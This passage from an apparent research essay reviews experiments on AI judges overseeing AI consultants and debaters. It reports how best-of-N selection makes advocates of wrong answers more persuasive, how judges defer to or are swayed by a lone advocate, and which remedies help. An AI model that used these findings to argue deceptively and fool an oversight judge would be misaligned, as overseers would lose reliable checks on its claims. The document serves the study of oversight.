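More direct evidence supports a third explanation, that models judge whether a text is plausible rather than whether its writer is sincere. Velutharambath and colleagues asked the models for reasons and categorized the ones that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave when it was wrong. When it accepted a deceptive text as honest, it often cited an honest tone, a coherent account or accurate facts. When it rejected an honest text, its most common reason was that the writer had the facts or the science wrong.

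Their camel examples are more troubling than that summary suggests. Two writers argued that the humps hold fat and two that they hold water, and in each pair only one writer believed the claim. Mistral-7B judged all four honest. In its explanations, it called the fat argument accurate and a water argument clear and accurate. A model that relied on its own knowledge would have objected to one side, but Mistral-7B seems to have accepted each confident argument as true, which would favor a lone advocate.

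A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and Mistral-7B is far weaker than the models people would now choose as judges. Still, plausibility explains more of the results than the other two candidate explanations do. Invented hotel stays and insincere arguments are usually plausible, so a model that judges by plausibility would accept most of them, as people accepted plausible falsehoods in the experiment by Vorms and colleagues. A denial from someone under interrogation is less plausible, which would fit Gemini's reversal. Plausibility does not explain why models with similar knowledge use such different criteria, and differences in their later training are the most likely cause.

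### What a hotel review can't show

Deciding whether a hotel reviewer is lying is a different task from deciding whether an AI advocate's claim is true, because an advocate can be sincerely wrong. The two skills may even conflict. Judging by plausibility is a mistake in the camel experiment because of how the researchers defined deception, but it is a reasonable way for a judge who knows something about the subject to assess whether an answer is right.

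The writer of a review, like most laboratory liars, also had only one attempt and couldn't adapt to the judge, which makes the tests too easy. But they are too hard in another way, because nothing in a review lets the reader find out whether the writer stayed at the hotel. The student judges at New York University, who could ask questions and demand quotations, reached a d' of about 1.4 against human consultants, roughly twice the eight models' average on the reviews. A model's d' on reviews could therefore underestimate how well it would do if it could do the same.

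Above all, a review can't answer an objection. If a reviewer praises the view of the river and the model knows that the hotel faces a car park, the model can catch the lie. An advocate who met the same objection could reply that the upper floors at the back overlook the water, and the judge would then have to decide whether that was a correction or a second lie. Whether a model holds to a sound objection or gives way to the first fluent reply depends on its response to pressure as well as on its criterion. A single verdict on a single text measures only the criterion.

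## Language models judging a single consultant

In a consultancy, a model judge can raise an objection and read the reply. In an early test, Khan and colleagues found that the judge gained little accuracy from this exchange. They used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and consultant. The consultant had read a story and defended an assigned answer to a question about it, while the judge had not read the story. The judge chose the correct one of two answers 48% of the time without help, 54% after three rounds with the consultant, and 92.5% when it could read the story itself.

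Half the consultants were wrong, so the judge's 54% accuracy gives consultants an incentive for truth of only 0.08. If the judge believed 95% of the consultants who were right, it disbelieved 13% of those who were wrong.

GPT-4 Turbo is far behind current models, but when Khan and colleagues compared several judges on 400 questions in 2024, the stronger ones did much better in debates and hardly any better in consultancies. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debates but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancies. Majority voting reduces random errors, so the judge probably made most of its errors in consultancies consistently.

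### What swayed the judges

Khan and colleagues also varied what the experts could send. Normally an expert could both quote the story and argue from it. When experts could only argue, judges became less accurate in both consultancies and debates. Judges became much more accurate when experts could only quote, because arguments helped experts defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

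Another test, on debates, used the software marks that show whether a quotation appears in the story. For 150 questions, the researchers altered the transcripts so that one side's genuine quotations were marked as unverified. With the original instructions, the judge ignored the marks, and its accuracy hardly changed whichever side they altered. After the researchers wrote stricter instructions about quotations, the judge gave less weight to those marked unverified.

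Khan and colleagues call this readiness to believe unverified quotations "sycophancy", but "credulity" is the better word because no user had expressed an opinion. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred longer arguments, and imposed word limits so that experts couldn't win by writing more.

Accuracy rose somewhat as consultancies lengthened towards six rounds, although both right and wrong consultants convinced the judge less often. The drop for both suggests that the judge applied a stricter criterion, but since accuracy rose, its doubt must have increased more for wrong consultants than for right ones. Kenton and colleagues, using other models and more kinds of question, found no significant difference between one round and three.

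### Selecting the most persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive by best-of-N selection, a cheap stand-in for training. They describe the steps for debate:

1. The expert model writes N versions of its next argument, up to 16 in the main experiments, with enough randomness that the versions differ.
2. Software filters out versions of the wrong length and checks every quotation against the story.
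3. A second model, which hasn't seen the story, reads the transcript with one version added. A stock sentence stands in for the opponent's reply.
4. This model picks an answer, and the software records how much probability it gave to the expert's side.
5. The version with the highest probability goes into the transcript, and the judge never sees the rest.

In one example, a debater argued that the narrator of a story doesn't regard a man called Gorb as a hero. The second model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after reading one version of the argument and 95.4% after reading another, so the first version would go to the judge. The second model and the main judge were both GPT-4 Turbo, so every argument that reached the judge had already scored higher than its alternatives with the same model.

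As N increased, consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at arguing for the truth and poor at arguing for falsehoods. Selection left more room to improve the arguments for falsehoods, partly by letting the models try deceptive approaches.

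Their debate data support this. The 16 versions written for a wrong answer differed far more in persuasiveness than the 16 written for a right one, and picking the best argument increases persuasiveness more when the arguments vary more. Suppose a judge accepts an average argument for the right answer 90% of the time and the best of 16 such arguments 95% of the time. For the wrong answer, the figures are 60% and 90%. Picking the best argument then cuts the judge's accuracy from 65% to 52.5%, and the incentive for truth from 0.30 to 0.05.

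Part of this effect is arithmetic. If a judge already believes nearly every consultant who is right, a consultant can become more successful only by winning more often when it is wrong. If the judge initially rejected many true claims, selection could also help consultants win more often when they are right.

Even the selected consultants may have lied less well than a determined liar would. Models assigned the wrong answer often conceded, despite instructions not to, and a small change to their prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. A concession gives the judge the right answer, so it raises measured accuracy regardless of the judge's skill.

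### When the consultant picks its own answer

Kenton and colleagues studied consultants defending their own answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, was the consultant, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The consultant's answer was right on 88% of questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions with no hidden text (on subjects such as mathematics and logic), and 71% of questions involving images.

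The judges were about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Training the consultant on their verdicts would therefore reward right and wrong answers about equally and could reinforce its existing mistakes.

Overall accuracy can hide this, since a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 84% on the questions with no hidden text.

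The judges caught more consultants arguing for wrong answers when those answers were assigned than when the consultants chose them. They did about equally well with consultants arguing for right answers in both cases. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions on which consultants chose the wrong answer were harder. A question that misleads Gemini 1.5 Pro may well mislead a weaker judge too, even before the judge hears an argument.

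Sincerity could also contribute. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI debaters are more persuasive when arguing in alignment with their own beliefs* (2025), which used subjective questions. If its conclusion also holds for factual questions, a consultant that believes a wrong answer will be more convincing than one instructed to argue for it. Assigned consultancy would then underestimate how often a judge accepts sincere errors. To separate the effect of sincerity from that of question difficulty, researchers could compare two consultants on the same question, one that believes the wrong answer and one assigned to defend it.

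### Judges that begin with an answer

Carro and colleagues recorded the judge's opinion before the consultant spoke. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, and the consultant was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from the same company. In one condition, the judge relied on its existing knowledge of the science and technology in question. In two others, the researchers gave it a true or a false belief about the wider topic, for example that humans have or haven't developed reliable supersonic aircraft.

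| Judge's starting point | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 84.4% | 76.6% | 22 of 162 | 7 of 30 |
| A true belief | 92% | 75% | 41 of 184 | 7 of 16 |
| A false belief | 11% | 21% | 16 of 22 | 36 of 178 |

The judge working from its own knowledge lost nearly eight points (p = 0.041). Some of the 22 right answers it abandoned were probably lucky guesses. With two options, a judge that guessed wrong on 30 questions would have guessed right on about 30 others. But if the consultant had changed only guesses, and had been equally persuasive on both sides, the judge should have gained about as many right answers as it lost, and it lost three times as many as it gained. Either it gave up some answers it knew, or the consultant argued better for the false statements.

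Adding an opponent didn't clearly prevent the loss. In debates on the same material, this judge's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a slightly smaller drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Hearing only one side may therefore explain little of the damage in this condition. The judge began with more knowledge than judges in this format are supposed to have, and reading a strong model's case for a falsehood may have been enough to make it less accurate.

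The results from judges with assigned beliefs are better evidence of a pull towards a lone speaker. Consultancy moved both groups away from their assigned belief, whether it was true or false, and Carro and colleagues interpret this as deference to the single advocate. Debate moved each group slightly further towards its assigned belief. This counts against the alternative explanation that judges changed some answers at random, which should have moved both groups towards 50% in debate as well as in consultancy.

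The consultant had no visible advantage here when it argued for the truth. The judges abandoned 22% of the right answers that matched a true belief and 20% of the wrong answers that matched a false one. If the consultant contradicted the judge in half of these cases, and every switch was towards the consultant, then it won over the judges it contradicted about 45% of the time when the consultant was wrong and 40% of the time when the consultant was right.

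However, this is weaker evidence of credulity because these judges were instructed to rely only on their assigned belief and the arguments, to leave general knowledge aside, and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that follows these instructions has little besides its assigned belief to weigh against a well-made false argument. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only model that judged consultancies in this study, so the size of the effect may be specific to that model.

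### People and models given the same material

Khan and colleagues tested people and models on the same 47 questions. In debates, people were right 88% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 76%. In consultancies, people were right 78% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 54%, so the gap doubled when the judge heard only one side.

Poor questioning doesn't seem to explain the model's result, because people did about as well when they only read transcripts in which GPT-4 Turbo had asked the questions. The replies evidently contained useful information that the model failed to use. It was also overconfident on the transcripts people had judged, especially in consultancies, where even its most confident verdicts weren't very accurate.

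In the study by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, people changed their answers much more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did when judging the same kind of statements with the same consultant model. People did so in 34 of 80 consultancies (43%), compared with 29 of 192 (15%) for Claude Sonnet 4 working from its own knowledge. People also became 16 points more confident, while Claude Sonnet 4 became about 4 points less confident.

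Prior knowledge probably explains much of this reversal. Neither kind of judge in the story experiment knew the answer, but Claude Sonnet 4 knew most of the science, while the human participants began close to guessing. The judges with assigned beliefs provide a rough check. Together, they began at 51.5%, almost exactly where people did, and changed their answer 25% of the time, more often than the judge using its own knowledge but less often than people. Claude Sonnet 4 is also a later model than GPT-4 Turbo, which could explain some of the difference between the studies.

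Rahman and colleagues had people and models judge the same COVID-19 claims. With debate, an ordinary model judge was right 69.8% of the time, almost the same as human judges. Models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. But judges that do well with debate won't necessarily do well with a single advocate, as the widening gap in the story experiment shows.

### Credulity, deference or lack of knowledge

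A judge that follows a wrong consultant may be credulous, meaning it accepts a case mainly because somebody has made it. It may instead be deferring sensibly to a model it expects to know more. Or it may lack the knowledge to find the flaw, and its verdict is then close to a guess.

Deference can be the best policy for a weak judge. If a consultant that chooses its own side is right 84% of the time, a judge that is right only 70% of the time alone should usually follow it. Deferring makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, even though they give the consultant no incentive to be honest. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were equally convinced by the consultant's right and wrong choices, but either this policy or credulity would produce that result.

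Other results are harder to explain as sensible deference. On the image questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was both judge and consultant, and both could see the image, so the judge had no reason to expect the consultant to have greater expertise. Yet the judge did significantly worse after a consultancy than when it answered alone. It had the same knowledge in both conditions, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the instructions for judges with assigned beliefs didn't describe the consultant as a stronger model or say how often it would be right, so those judges could have inferred expertise only from the arguments.

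Judges in the story experiment needed help because they hadn't read the story. But people hadn't read it either, and they got much more out of the consultant than the models did, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Poor reasoning about omissions could explain it, without any special readiness to believe on the models' part. A judge that never considers what a dishonest consultant would have left out will accept selective quotations, even if it is willing to reject a bad argument.

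Familiar writing may also make judges more credulous. Many of these judges heard a consultant from their own model family. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest, and they suspect that models favour writing from their own family. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign of this preference in their rankings. A direct test would give the same judge two equally capable consultants, one from its own family and one from another.

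One experiment could distinguish between the three main explanations. The judge would first answer each question alone, many times and with the question worded differently, so researchers could tell consistent knowledge from lucky guesses. It would then hear a consultant defend each answer in separate runs. Researchers would tell the judge in some runs that a coin flip had chosen the consultant's side, and in others that a stronger model had chosen it as the correct one. The arguments would stay the same.

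| Explanation | Answers the judge steadily knew | Coin flip chose the side | Stronger model chose the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulity | Abandons many of them | Keeps following the consultant | Follows about as often |
| Sensible deference | Abandons them only for a source it rates above itself | Goes back to its own answers | Follows much more often |
| Lack of knowledge | Keeps them | Guesses where it has no answer | Follows only where it has no answer |

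Each explanation could be true of different questions, so researchers would need to analyse the questions whose answers the judge knows separately from those it doesn't. The experiment suits models better than people because researchers can start a model afresh for every run, whereas a person can't forget the case for one answer before hearing the case for the other.

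## Warnings, base-rate information and training for the judge

The simplest remedies for credulity that leave the hearing unchanged are to warn the judge, tell the judge how often advocates are wrong, or train the judge to spot deceit. A general warning doesn't identify which claims are false, and in the laboratory experiments on lying, suspicion mostly made judges distrust everyone. Studies of false news have tested similar remedies on much larger groups.

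### Warnings about false news

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports a May 2017 experiment in which about 2,560 Americans recruited online saw nine political headlines, six false and three true. About half first read a general warning modelled on the tips for spotting false news that Facebook had put at the top of users' feeds. The rest saw a similar image with harmless instructions. The warning modestly lowered belief in the false headlines, but it also lowered belief in the true ones.

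Some participants also saw a tag, either "Disputed" or "Rated false", under false headlines. The tags reduced belief in those headlines somewhat more than the general warning did, and "Rated false" had the largest effect. Neither tag measurably changed belief in untagged headlines, although Clayton and colleagues cite other research suggesting that tags can make untagged false headlines seem more accurate. Tags can help people tell true headlines from false ones because a fact-checker has already separated them, whereas a judge who hears a single advocate has no such help.

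Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They also wrote a new version of each, hoping to avoid side effects. For example, the new literacy tips explained how to recognise biased reporting instead of fake news. In the United States and Poland, almost all the interventions reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones, and the new versions did no better than the old. In Hong Kong the effects were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant. A follow-up survey in the United States a week later found no remaining effect on belief in either kind of claim.

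The harm done by a stricter criterion depends on whether people already lean towards belief or disbelief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that people rated true news as 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. People who judge headlines in experiments therefore lean towards disbelief, whereas people who judge strangers' messages lean towards belief. If a warning against credulity makes headline readers more sceptical, it strengthens the bias they already have.

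The difference may come from the material. The false news that fact-checkers pick out is often implausible, and readers usually know something about the subject. A judge hearing an expert on an unfamiliar question has neither advantage, and may have more credulity to correct.

### The dispute over inoculation games

Inoculation is a more ambitious kind of warning. In online games such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players learn common techniques of misinformation from weakened examples. Early studies reported that players became better at spotting false news, but some of these studies barely tested how players judged true news. In two of the experiments, participants rated 18 false items and only three true ones, and the researchers left the true ones out of their main analysis.

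Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed ratings of true and false news items from five earlier studies of inoculation games. They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, which, unlike d', doesn't assume bell curves of equal width. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players stricter, meaning that they called more items of both kinds false, but didn't improve discrimination. In one experiment, 58 people who had played *Bad News* were stricter immediately afterwards and still stricter 13 weeks later, but no better at telling true from false. Among 1,771 players of *Go Viral!*, strictness rose clearly, but the area under the curve rose only from 0.89 to 0.90.

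A higher measure of strictness could mean that players demand more evidence before believing a headline, or that the game makes every headline look more suspicious while their cut-off stays the same. True-or-false verdicts can't distinguish between these explanations, and players believe true news less often in either case.

Later replications gave similar results. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, report four experiments with more true items, in which the game reduced belief in true tweets as much as in false ones, or almost as much. An Indian study had found better discrimination between true and false items, and that result survived the reanalysis. But *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a replication of that study that varied which headlines came before and after the game, and neither discrimination nor strictness changed significantly overall.

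The main reply is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical of news in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the improvement appears along the whole ROC curve, so a change in strictness can't explain it.

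This is the larger body of evidence, and it makes it hard to claim that inoculation never improves discrimination. Experiments with about a hundred people could easily have missed a modest gain. The effect on belief in real news still seems to vary with the items. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, *Bad News* improved discrimination in two large experiments, but belief in real news fell with two sets of items and rose with a third. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation helped people recognise false arguments for delaying climate action and didn't lower their belief in true statements, but the effect was small and the analysis was exploratory.

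Even a real gain from the games might not carry over to judging a lone advocate. The games teach people to notice manipulative techniques, which helps when false items use those techniques more than true ones do. A consultant who defends a wrong answer with calm prose and accurate quotations may use none of these techniques.

### Training people to detect lies

Training in lie detection has worked better than warnings. Hauch and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that training improved accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. In the studies that reported truths and lies separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations on lies and barely changed on truths. If training had only made people more suspicious, their accuracy on truths should have fallen. Training on what speakers say helped more than training on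 how they behave, which fits the evidence that words are a better clue to deception than demeanour.

Professional training can also increase distrust without improving accuracy. In *"He's Guilty!"*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) applied signal detection theory to police investigators and to other people trained in detecting deception. Both groups were more inclined than untrained people to judge a speaker deceptive, but no better at telling liars from honest speakers, a pattern Meissner and Kassin called investigator bias. An investigator who questions mostly guilty suspects may have good reason to expect lies, but that expectation is harmful when the suspect is innocent.

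The two findings are compatible if the result depends on what the training teaches. Training can raise sensitivity only if it teaches cues that separate truths from lies in the cases the judge will face. Nobody has yet established such cues for judging AI advocates. Detail won't work as a cue because a language model can easily invent it.

### Advice from an AI lie detector

A judge could instead consult a lie-detecting machine. The experiment by Loconte and colleagues with a fictitious AI detector shows how much of such advice people might use. The version that was right 89% of the time had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, but participants who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. With the version that was right 54% of the time, participants reached 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's own 0.54.

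On the usual assumptions, the detector's area under the ROC curve of 0.90 corresponds to a d' of about 1.8, and the 0.76 for people who saw its advice corresponds to about 1.0. The experiment had no group without a detector, but 1.0 is far above the average of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for unaided judges. The advice therefore probably raised people's sensitivity, though they would have done better still by copying the detector's answers.

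Participants' reluctance to accuse probably explains part of the loss. When the accurate detector classified a statement as a lie, participants' ratings were on average 17 points closer to "truthful" than the detector's, on a 100-point scale. When it classified a statement as truthful, their ratings were only about three points further from "truthful" than the detector's. Some of this could be hedging, since people who answer near the middle of the scale differ most from the detector when it is most confident. But hedging should affect both kinds of verdict alike, and the difference grew with the detector's confidence only for statements it classified as lies.

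Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people could choose whether to see a detector's verdict. Those who asked for it were more likely to follow an accusation than those who received it automatically. A judge who wants help may use it better, though people who ask may differ in other ways from people who don't.

No detector for everyday statements is as good as the fictitious one. Such a detector would also test for insincerity, so it would miss an advocate that sincerely believes a wrong answer.

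### Giving models a theory of deception

Researchers can change a model judge by adding text to its prompt. Markowitz and Levine did this in 2026 with seven theories of deception, using the same four models and 700 statements as in their test of lie detection. Each prompt set out the principles of one theory. In half the runs, software also searched the theory's main publications for the six passages most relevant to the statement and added them to the prompt.

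The share of statements the models judged true varied widely across the seven theories. It was 32% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details somebody could check and liars avoid them, and 88% with truth-default theory. Accuracy varied much less, from 51% to 59%. Because 416 of the 700 statements were honest, a judge who believed every statement would have been right 59.4% of the time, more often than the models were under any of the theories.

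The effect of the theories is clearest in the hotel reviews, half of which were fake. These figures combine all four models and come from the runs without added passages.

| Theory in the prompt | Real reviews accepted | Fakes caught | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 71% | 70% | 71% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Verifiability approach | 79% | 65% | 72% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
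| Ekman's leakage approach | 96% | 30% | 63% | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| Truth-default theory | 99.8% | 3.5% | 52% | 1.0 | −2.3 |

Accuracy varied by 20 percentage points, but sensitivity (d') hardly varied. The d' for truth-default theory is the least certain, because the models rejected only one real review in 400. Ekman's approach concerns facial expressions and other signs of emotion, which a written review can't show. Models using it still separated real reviews from fakes about as well as models looking for checkable details, but they were much more likely to judge a review real.

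Sensitivity (d') depended on the material rather than the approach the models used. When judging opinions about friends, the models called 91% of them true with truth-default theory and 41% true with details and complications, but d' was about 0.1 in both cases.

The retrieved passages made little difference. With truth-default theory in the prompt, the models called 88% of statements true whether or not they also received passages. A short summary of a theory was evidently enough to set their criterion for calling a statement true. The study has no condition without a theory, so it doesn't measure how far each theory moved the models from their usual behaviour.

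Truth-default theory describes how people behave and doesn't recommend believing everything, but the models seem to have treated the description as an instruction. Trying to make a model judge less credulous by explaining the human tendency to believe could therefore have the opposite effect.

### Telling models the base rate

In theory, a stated base rate should shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this with a different judgement, whether a person or an AI system wrote a German text. Laubrock used six open-weight models, each in two versions, a base model trained only to continue text and the same model after further training as an assistant. A sentence in the prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written.

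Raising the stated base rate from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both rates. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough for a clean test, the criterion moved reliably in all of them, and sensitivity changed reliably in three.

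The models often shifted by far too little or too much. When the stated share of AI-written texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that a text is AI-written rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply the odds for every text by 16. The base models multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4. After later training, five of the six models overreacted, multiplying them by between about 40 and more than 50,000. Wording also affected the factor, which for one small Gemma model fell from about 42,000 to about 270 when the sentence gave the share of human texts first.

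These factors are calculated as if the model's internal probabilities were its real degree of belief, but the later training had made those probabilities more extreme in general. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and judged authorship, not truth. Still, the result agrees with the hotel-review experiment by Barkett and colleagues, in which a stated base rate changed how often models said "true" but not how well they judged. Anyone who gives a model judge a base rate should use claims with known answers to check that it shifts the verdicts by a sensible amount.

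### Labelled examples and further training

Laubrock's models had a lot of room to improve their sensitivity. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well, with a median d' of 1.35 for short chat messages and more for longer texts. The d' of the models' own answers was often near zero and sometimes negative. In the negative cases, the models rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, and a stricter or laxer criterion can't correct that reversed ordering.

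Putting 16 correctly labelled texts in the prompt reliably raised sensitivity in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two labelled texts hardly helped. Unlike a warning, labelled examples show the judge which features go with which answer. Two of the assistants still had negative sensitivity on the chat messages after seeing all 16.

Further training had a stronger effect but also a worse side effect. Laubrock trained one base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. Compared with training on the conversations alone, this improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages. The model applied what it had learned from news to chats, where the features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing.

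A judge trained on one kind of advocate could fail on another. If the dishonest advocates in its training data are vague, it may learn to distrust vagueness and still believe a better advocate's precise falsehoods. Researchers therefore need to test the judge on subjects and advocates that weren't in its training data.

### When stricter judging pays

A stricter criterion for believing claims can be right even if it does not improve sensitivity. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that disbelieving the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood, and compare people who reject sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines with people who believe that 5G towers cause the disease. In other cases, believing a falsehood may do more harm. The right criterion depends on how much harm each error would do and on how often claims are true.

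Suppose a company has 100 code changes, each with an AI agent's assurance that the change is safe, and 90 of the assurances are true. Accepting an unsafe change costs $1,000 in repairs. Rejecting a safe one wastes either $50 or $200 of an engineer's time. The credulous, distrustful and discerning judges are those from the first section.

| Judge | Safe changes rejected | Unsafe changes accepted | Total cost at $50 | Total cost at $200 |
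|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Credulous | 9 | 7 | $7,450 | $8,800 |
| Distrustful | 63 | 1 | $4,150 | $13,600 |
| Discerning | 9 | 4 | $4,450 | $5,800 |
| Rejects everything | 90 | 0 | $4,500 | $18,000 |

If a wrongful rejection costs $50, a warning that turned the credulous judge into the distrustful one would save $3,300, although d' would stay at 0.76. If a wrongful rejection costs $200, the same warning would lose $4,800. The warning saves money when the cost of accepting a false claim, divided by the cost of rejecting a true one, is greater than the odds that a claim is true. Those odds are 9 to 1 here, and the cost ratio is 20 in the first case and 5 in the second.

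The distrustful judge isn't much of an asset even at $50, since the company would pay only $350 more by rejecting every change unread. The discerning judge does slightly worse than the distrustful one at that price, but only because its criterion is too lax for these costs. The best criterion for any judge, on the usual equal-width bell curves, is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × A/R] / d'

where p is the share of claims that are true, A is the cost of accepting a false one and R is the cost of rejecting a true one. At $50, the discerning judge should move from −0.51 to about +0.52. It would then reject 36 safe changes and accept one unsafe one, at a total cost of about $2,800. Sensitivity is worth far more once the criterion suits the costs.

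The formula also shows when credulity is sensible. If 95% of claims are true and accepting a false claim is nearly ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, the credulous judge's criterion of −0.90 is the best one. When true and false claims are equally likely and both errors are equally bad, as in a typical consultancy, the best criterion is zero.

A small mistake about the base rate can change which judge is cheaper. If 97 of the 100 assurances were true instead of 90, the credulous judge would again be cheaper than the distrustful one, even at $50 a rejection. The company would need to check a sample of changes independently to learn which figure was right. It would also need to keep checking, because an agent that learns from the judge's verdicts may change how often its assurances are true.

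## Changes to the procedure: opponents, checkable evidence and several judges

A judge who is given a warning or a base rate still hears only one side of the case. Other remedies change the procedure so that the judge also sees something the advocate didn't choose to show.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues tested a very simple change with 192 people recruited online. Before questioning a chatbot, half of them read two arguments written by a model, one for each possible answer. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave a probability for each answer unaided, then questioned the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and gave a second probability. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer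 was right on exactly three of each person's four.

People in both groups moved towards the model's answer, but those who had read both arguments moved less (1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60). Someone starting at 50% would end at about 74% after reading both arguments, compared with about 83% in the other group. The group that read both arguments was also more accurate on questions where the model was wrong (p < 0.001). Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be chance. Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by always adopting the model's answer.

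Reading both arguments probably made people both more sceptical of the model and somewhat more discerning. The probabilities suggest only scepticism, because reading both arguments reduced movement towards the model's answer without a detectable difference between its right and wrong answers. The verdicts suggest some discernment too. Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. Suppose 48 of those came from people who had read both arguments and 24 from the others, which is about as large a gap as the p-value requires. The overall accuracies then imply that people who had read both arguments accepted 81% of the model's right answers, and the others 84%. On those figures, reading both arguments raises d' from about 0.3 to 0.9 and moves the criterion from −0.8 to −0.4.

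That conclusion rests on an exploratory analysis, and some of the 72 successes required no scepticism. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when researchers asked it beforehand. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

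Calibration was worse in the group that read both arguments, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. The same confidence would have been costly in a consultancy, where the expert is wrong half the time. (The scores seem to add the squared errors on both answers. On that version, always reporting 50% would score 0.5, and always giving the model's answer 75% would score 0.375.)

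### Why an objection differs from a warning

In Levine's terms, a general warning and an opponent's objection are both triggers for suspicion. The warning gives the judge the same reason to doubt every claim, whereas the objection directs the judge to one claim, and the judge can often test it.

Suppose an opponent objects to every claim, and the judge can confirm the objection for 50% of false claims and 5% of true ones. The objection alone carries no information, because the opponent always objects. But starting from even odds, a confirmed objection raises the probability that the claim is false to 91%, and an objection that fails the check raises the probability that the claim is true to 66%. In the earlier example of a lone advocate who hid contrary evidence nine times in ten, hearing no flaw raised the probability that the claim was true to only 53%.

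The programming and logic experiments by Elasky and colleagues show that adding a critic can help a model judge. The critic first decided whether it agreed with a proposed solution and then argued for its view. It could point to something specific, such as an input on which a program fails. With three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by between 7.3 and 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected stayed roughly the same. The incentive for truth therefore rose by about 0.07 to 0.10, which blanket distrust could not have achieved without rejecting more right solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

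With the other two pairs, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had the critic's opinion to read. The judge summarised the criticism as testimony when it should have tested it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that before relying on a critic, it's worth measuring whether it spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge will check what it says.

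A judge can also hear the decisive objection and fail to use it. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. Twelve were on logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing side had correctly identified the flaw. In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues worried about a related case, where one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The opponent's reply may then depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

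### Style still sways judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could win debates for either side. They had language models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four devices: anchoring the judge on an early claim, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The side with the device accused the real culprit in half the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

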